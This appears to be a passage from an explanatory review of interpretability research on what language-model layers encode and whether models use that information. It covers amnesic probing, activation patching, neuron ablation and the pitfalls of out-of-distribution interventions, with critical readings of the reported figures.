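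In a different kind of experiment, running blocks of layers from the second half of the model twice made its final predictions more certain, which is evidence for the last stage. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, several stages can occur in one layer, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

### Are the middle layers the best or a low point?

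Skean and colleagues often found the best layer near the middle, whereas Rizwan and colleagues found that scores on several kinds of MTEB task dipped at 40% to 60% depth and were highest in the last few layers. A model can have a dip in the middle and still do better at an intermediate layer than at the last one. For example, if it scores 50, 62, 58, 65 and 60 at five evenly spaced depths, the fourth score is five points higher than the last. Both groups found that the last layer often isn't the best, but they disagree about where the best layer is and whether low entropy is a sign of good representations.

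The choice of tasks explains little of this. Rizwan and colleagues found the dip on four types of task, including retrieval. Skean and colleagues left out retrieval, but 22 of their 32 tasks belong to the other three types.

Differences in pooling may explain more. In the paraphrase test by Rizwan and colleagues, the dip appeared mainly when they averaged the token vectors. Cheng and colleagues used the last token instead, which could be why they found no similar dip in their syntactic and semantic tasks. Pooling is less likely to explain the disagreement with Skean and colleagues, who also averaged token vectors when comparing prompts.

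Differences between the models seem to matter more. Skean and colleagues studied BERT and Pythia, among others, while Rizwan and colleagues studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and specialised embedding models. In Li and Subramani's English results, information about word identity fell and then recovered in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, but only declined in BERT and Pythia. The dip may therefore be more typical of some newer decoders. Entropy can't fully explain the dip, since Rizwan and colleagues saw a similar one in a model with full attention whose entropy hardly changed with depth.

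The results also depend on how meaning is measured. Lad and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues used MTEB tasks, which use one vector for a whole text. The middle layers could therefore separate the senses of a word well even if averaged vectors from those layers do worse on whole sentences. Testing Pythia and Gemma 3 on the same tasks, with both kinds of pooling, would show how much of the conflict comes from differences between the models.

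### How the measure changes the stages

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) applied several measures to the same 31 models, using text from 30 MTEB tasks. One measure represents the main directions of variation in each layer's vectors as a point, then calculates how sharply the path through these points bends. Another measures how many nearest neighbours an input keeps from one layer to the next. If the neighbours change from {a, b, c} to {b, c, d}, two of the four distinct neighbours appear in both layers, so the score is 0.5.

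| Kind of model | Relative depth of the sharpest bend | Neighbours kept, last third of layers minus first third |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding models built on encoders | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Embedding models built on decoders | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Ordinary decoders | 0.78 | +0.121 |

In both kinds of decoder, the path bends most sharply in the late layers, where inputs keep more of their neighbours than in the early ones. Representations can undergo a major transition as measured by the bend while settling down as measured by their neighbours, because rotating all the vectors together changes their directions but leaves every neighbour in place. CKA wouldn't register such a rotation.

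None of these measures directly shows how much a layer matters to the model's answers. A common shortcut is to score each layer as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, on the assumption that a layer that changes its input little is unimportant. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with the accuracy lost when each layer was removed. Across ten datasets, the strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

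They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, since near misses count as errors and a random ranking of the 28 layers they compared would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The share of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

Layer 16 of OLMo changes its input only slightly, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66%. Later layers can amplify a small change until it alters the answer. Layer 16 is halfway through the model, in the region that Lad and colleagues found robust in GPT-2 and Pythia, so a decoder's middle layers are not always robust.

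The importance of a layer also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but only about 1% on a programming dataset. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved its accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25% and reduced it on the programming dataset by about 6%. Layer importance had looked much the same across tasks when measured by cosine similarity.

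## Does the model use the concepts that are found in its layers?

The model uses some of them. Probes find both parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, but removing the part-of-speech information badly damages word prediction, while removing the phrase boundaries does not harm it. In one small decoder, 18 neurons and a single attention head are responsible for most of the agreement between subject and verb. There is less evidence for larger models, and some of the recent studies that report a gap between what a model encodes and what it uses have weak controls.

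Deleting a whole layer shows that the layer matters, but not which information in it matters. To test one concept, researchers have to change that concept and leave everything else unchanged.

### Why readable information may have no effect

Later layers read a vector $h$ through weight matrices. If a matrix $W$ maps a direction $v$ to zero, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,$$

and moving along $v$ changes nothing further on. Suppose a word's vector is $(2, 1)$ at the start of a phrase and $(2, -1)$ elsewhere, and the rest of the model reads only the first number. A probe can separate the two cases perfectly, yet the model's output is the same for both.

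This can easily happen in a real model. The residual stream keeps most of what earlier layers wrote, so a layer may still hold information that the model has finished using. A probe may also succeed by reading a different property that tends to occur with the one it was trained on. Tests that use a probe to score the result, like Li and Subramani's steering test, have the same problem.

### Removing a property

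Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words.

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
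4. Pass the remaining vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

For a probe with a single direction $w$, the second step is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

With $h = (3, 2)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the result is $h' = (0.5, -0.5)$. Its dot product with $w$ is zero, so this probe can no longer distinguish between words.

Any damage to a vector could make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In this test, BERT's input included the words, and its accuracy was 94% before they removed any directions.

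| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
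| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for parts of speech are the most convincing, because removing random directions did far less harm. The result for dependency labels is weak, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which destroys almost everything whichever directions are removed. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test on masked words, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions, and removing random directions did exactly as much harm.

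Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that a probe finds but the last layer doesn't need. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers. On masked words, however, removing them lowered the score by about one point, slightly more than the random control did.

They conclude that probe accuracy doesn't predict importance, since the rank correlation between the two was close to zero ($p = 0.871$). This conclusion depends on how one measures a probe's success. A probe for named entities scores 93.5%, but guessing gets 86.1%. When the properties are ranked by their probes' gain over guessing, the correlation with the loss in word prediction is 0.77. Both correlations are weak evidence because they cover only six properties, and the phrase boundaries are better evidence.

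Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each damaged vector and retrained the prediction layer. If only the label was missing, accuracy should recover. It rose to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech, 92.7% for fine ones and 73.8% for dependency labels, compared with about 97% to 98% when labels were attached to undamaged vectors. Removing coarse parts of speech therefore removed little else, but removing dependency labels also removed a good deal of other information.

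Researchers can also change a property instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the information about relative clauses in BERT-style models to test whether the models use it when predicting agreement.

### Swapping activations between two sentences

Activation patching changes a property by replacing its value with one from another input. For example, the two inputs could be "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are".

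1. Run the model on the plural sentence and save the activations of one component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.
2. Run it on the singular sentence, but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the prediction moves from "is" towards "are".

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues used this test and a related one in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) to find out how Pythia 1B handles agreement. They measured the model's preference by the agreement gap $G$, the average of $\log p(\text{is}) - \log p(\text{are})$ over such pairs. The gap was 3.48 for sentences that needed "is" and −3.48 for sentences that needed "are".

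A set of components is sufficient if swapping its activations moves the gap from one value to the other. It is necessary if replacing its activations with their average, which is called mean ablation, reduces the gap to zero:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{other}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G_{\text{original}}}.$$

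Researchers need both tests because models often encode the same information in more than one place. If two neurons each encode whether the subject is singular or plural, replacing one neuron's activation with its average may not change the prediction, even though either neuron could determine it.

Yao and colleagues found a set of 18 neurons and one attention head that was 83% sufficient and 78% necessary:

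$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 0.83, \qquad \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 0.78.$$

Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 (the model's layers are numbered 0 to 15), and respond mainly to plurals. The head, in layer 13, carries the information to the position where the model predicts the verb. The other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, then raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms. Swapping a single learned direction in the head's output had about the same effect as swapping the whole output. On sentences from Wikipedia, the set was 82% sufficient and 73% necessary.

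This is good evidence that the model uses grammatical number. It also suggests that "which layer holds syntax?" is an incomplete question, because on this route the model uses number at the subject's position from layer 1, but the information doesn't reach the verb's position until layer 13. The route also changed during training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the model was 99.0% accurate and relied mostly on two heads in layer 15. It later came to rely on the head in layer 13 instead, with little change in accuracy.

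Yao and colleagues chose the final neurons partly by hand and don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number. The circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

### Words and context in GPT-2

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used patching to test the order of layers directly. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the study swapped activations one layer at a time between sentences that differed in sentiment. Replacing a positive word with a negative one had its strongest effects in layers 0 to 3, and these effects varied little with the surrounding sentence. For changes such as negation and sarcasm, layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. No kind of change peaked in the middle layers, where Hatua had expected context to matter most.

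The early-layer result fits probing studies, which found a contrast between words and everything else. The late-layer result is less certain because the effect was measured with a linear probe on the last layer, so patching that layer directly changes the representation the probe reads. A large effect there may involve no further processing by GPT-2, and the test does not show that the model's next-word predictions would change. Some of the supposed changes of context were also just word swaps, such as "incredible" for "abysmal". Their effects peaked in the last layer too, which conflicts with the finding that word swaps matter most in early layers.

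### Switching off neurons

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (May 2026), Griffiths and Musolesi asked whether decoders use particular neurons for semantic roles. They trained a linear probe on frozen GPT-2 and Pythia models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking the right words in a sentence. They then zeroed the neurons that best distinguished agents (the ones who act) and measured the change in F1 on questions about agents.

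| Model | Agent neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia 160M | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia 410M | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The random control shows that the losses in the smallest models are specific to these neurons. Griffiths and Musolesi infer that larger models spread semantic roles over more of the network. Another possible explanation is that the method catches a smaller share of the relevant neurons in wider models, because it selects at most 20 per layer whatever the model's size. Neurons for time expressions show the opposite trend in GPT-2, with a loss of 0.5 points in the small model and 3.9 in the medium one.

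They also switched off whole attention and feed-forward components. It took 11.3 of the 24 components in GPT-2 Small to account for 80% of the total effect, and 21.3 of the 48 in GPT-2 Medium. The number rises, but the proportion falls from 47% to 44%, so this is hardly evidence that the effect is more widely distributed in the larger model.

In a different test, they switched neurons off before fine-tuning four small models they had trained themselves. In the largest, this improved F1 on agents by 14.4 points, which they interpret as a sign of interference between neurons. But that figure comes from one training run, on a subset where the intact model's overall F1 was only 5.4%, compared with 65.8% on the full test. This result is too fragile to support a claim about how larger models work.

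The study shows no common depth for semantic roles either. Probes for them did best 92% and 71% of the way through the two GPT-2 models, but 17%, 33% and 42% of the way through the three Pythia models.

### From clusters to the concept behind one prediction

Clusters describe what a model groups together in general. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) uses them to explain single predictions, with a method called LACOAT.

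1. Cluster the representations of the training data at each layer, as Dalvi and colleagues did for BERT.
2. For a new sentence, find the tokens that contributed most to the prediction. A gradient-based method gives each token a score, and LACOAT keeps the top tokens that together make up half of the total.
3. Use a logistic regression classifier to assign each of these tokens to a cluster.
4. Ask ChatGPT what the sentence or word has in common with the members of the cluster, without telling it the prediction.

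In models fine-tuned for sentiment, the most important token in the last layer is usually the special token at the start of the input. This token represents the whole text, so its cluster consists of other texts. When BERT wrongly classified one negative film review as positive, the review's cluster contained both praise and complaints, a hint that the prediction was doubtful.

The third step is less reliable in the model's top layers. For BERT's last layer, the classifier chose the correct cluster for 84.2% of words in part-of-speech tagging and 68.2% in sentiment classification. The correct cluster was among its top five choices 99.1% and 94.2% of the time, respectively, so most mistakes were probably between similar clusters. When four people reviewed 50 explanations, the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases. ChatGPT's text helped in 17 and made no difference in 29.

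An explanation is faithful if it names a concept the model relied on. To test this, Yu and colleagues averaged the vectors in the most important cluster and subtracted this average from the special token's vector in RoBERTa's last layer. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Original accuracy | After subtracting the concept | Predictions changed by the concept | Predictions changed by random vectors |
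|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The concept vectors clearly matter more than random ones, but this doesn't show that the model relied on the specific concept in the explanation. In the last layer of the sentiment model, 95% of clusters consisted almost entirely of texts with the same label, positive or negative. Subtracting the average of any positive cluster would remove much of what marks a text as positive, whatever else the texts in that cluster share. It would also remove whatever all the vectors have in common. A stricter control would subtract a different cluster with the same label. If that changed just as many predictions, the test would show only that RoBERTa uses the overall sentiment of a text.

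### Information that models don't express

If a model holds information it fails to use, a probe should succeed where the model's answers fail. Lu and colleagues tested this with 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, so choosing the nearest noun gives the wrong answer in the second sentence.

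They compared three measures on the same choice between two names: the model's answers to prompts, the logit lens at its best layer, and a linear probe at its best layer.

| Model | Answers | Logit lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |

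In all seven models, the probe did at least as well as the logit lens, which did at least as well as the model's answers. The probe and the lens were each scored at their best layer, which favours them, especially with so few sentences. On "promise" sentences, Qwen3 14B chose the right paraphrase only 58.3% of the time, although a probe identified the right person every time.

Two of the study's own controls weaken the conclusion. Averaging over both orders of the answer options raised the 14B model's accuracy on "promise" sentences to between 93.8% and 95.8%, so much of its apparent failure came from the order of the options. However, a third way of scoring its answers still gave 50%. The small Qwen model stayed well below its probe after the same correction. But in all six smaller models, the probes for these sentences did much worse on verbs they hadn't seen in training. They had partly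 learned which verbs go with which answer, so the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' is doubtful here too.

The patching results are more informative about layers. Lu and colleagues replaced the hidden representations of one sentence with those of another of the same type and counted how many wrong answers became right, compared with a control replacement. In two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or close to the layer where the probe did best. In the two instruction-tuned Qwen models, it worked best ten layers later. In the smaller one, the probe peaked at layer 16, while patching at layer 26 beat the control by 37 percentage points. Adding the probe's direction to the vectors changed no answers until the addition was so strong that the model simply favoured one option. The layer where a concept is easiest to read may therefore not be the layer where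 the model uses it.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for analogies. One task was to rank passages from Augustine's Latin sermons by how closely their structure paralleled a given phrase. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if all the true parallels come first. Probes on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.93, but the instruction-tuned version scored 0.18 when prompted.

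However, parallel phrases are usually close together, and ranking passages by distance alone scored 0.98. The probes used vectors from the full sermon, which can reveal position, so they could have succeeded without any representation of the parallel. The prompts hid position by listing the candidates in random order. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 when prompted, so the task is possible without position, but this doesn't show that Llama had the necessary information.

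For analogies between whole stories, probes and prompts both scored about 0.35 on Llama. The prompted models ordered pairs of stories correctly about as often as expected by chance, so the agreement may just mean that neither method found anything.

### When the intervention creates the effect

Removing or swapping part of a vector can produce a vector that never occurs when the model runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with natural vectors that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that enough such swaps will produce a vector outside the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes.

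Suppose a later neuron computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$. Inside the circle, $x_1 + x_2$ never exceeds about 1.41, so the neuron is always off. At $(1, 1)$ its activation is 0.5. If the neuron promotes the answer that researchers expected, the swap seems to confirm their hypothesis, even though the effect came through a pathway that the model never normally uses.

Grant and colleagues found such shifts in three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstructions and swaps along learned directions. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, as with the direction $v$ earlier, but we can't tell whether it is harmless from a correct-looking output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites related evidence that swaps can work through a normally dormant pathway, though researchers disagree about how common this is.

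Several precautions reduce the risk. Mean ablation sets a neuron to its average value instead of one it may never take, although the average can be unusual too. Resampling replaces an activation with one from another real input, and optimal ablation chooses the replacement that distorts the model least. Grant and colleagues train the swap to produce vectors close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the shift away from natural vectors without lowering accuracy on the intended behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* objects that the training reduces all shifts rather than targeting the harmful ones.

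Researchers can also flag suspicious vectors afterwards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of natural ones, taking their covariance $\Sigma$ into account:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the library flags any activation with $D > 2$. This threshold suits a single number better than a long vector. If the natural vectors follow a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, a typical one has a distance of about 28, so the test would flag nearly all of them. The library then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is large, but a genuine cause would also produce a large effect.
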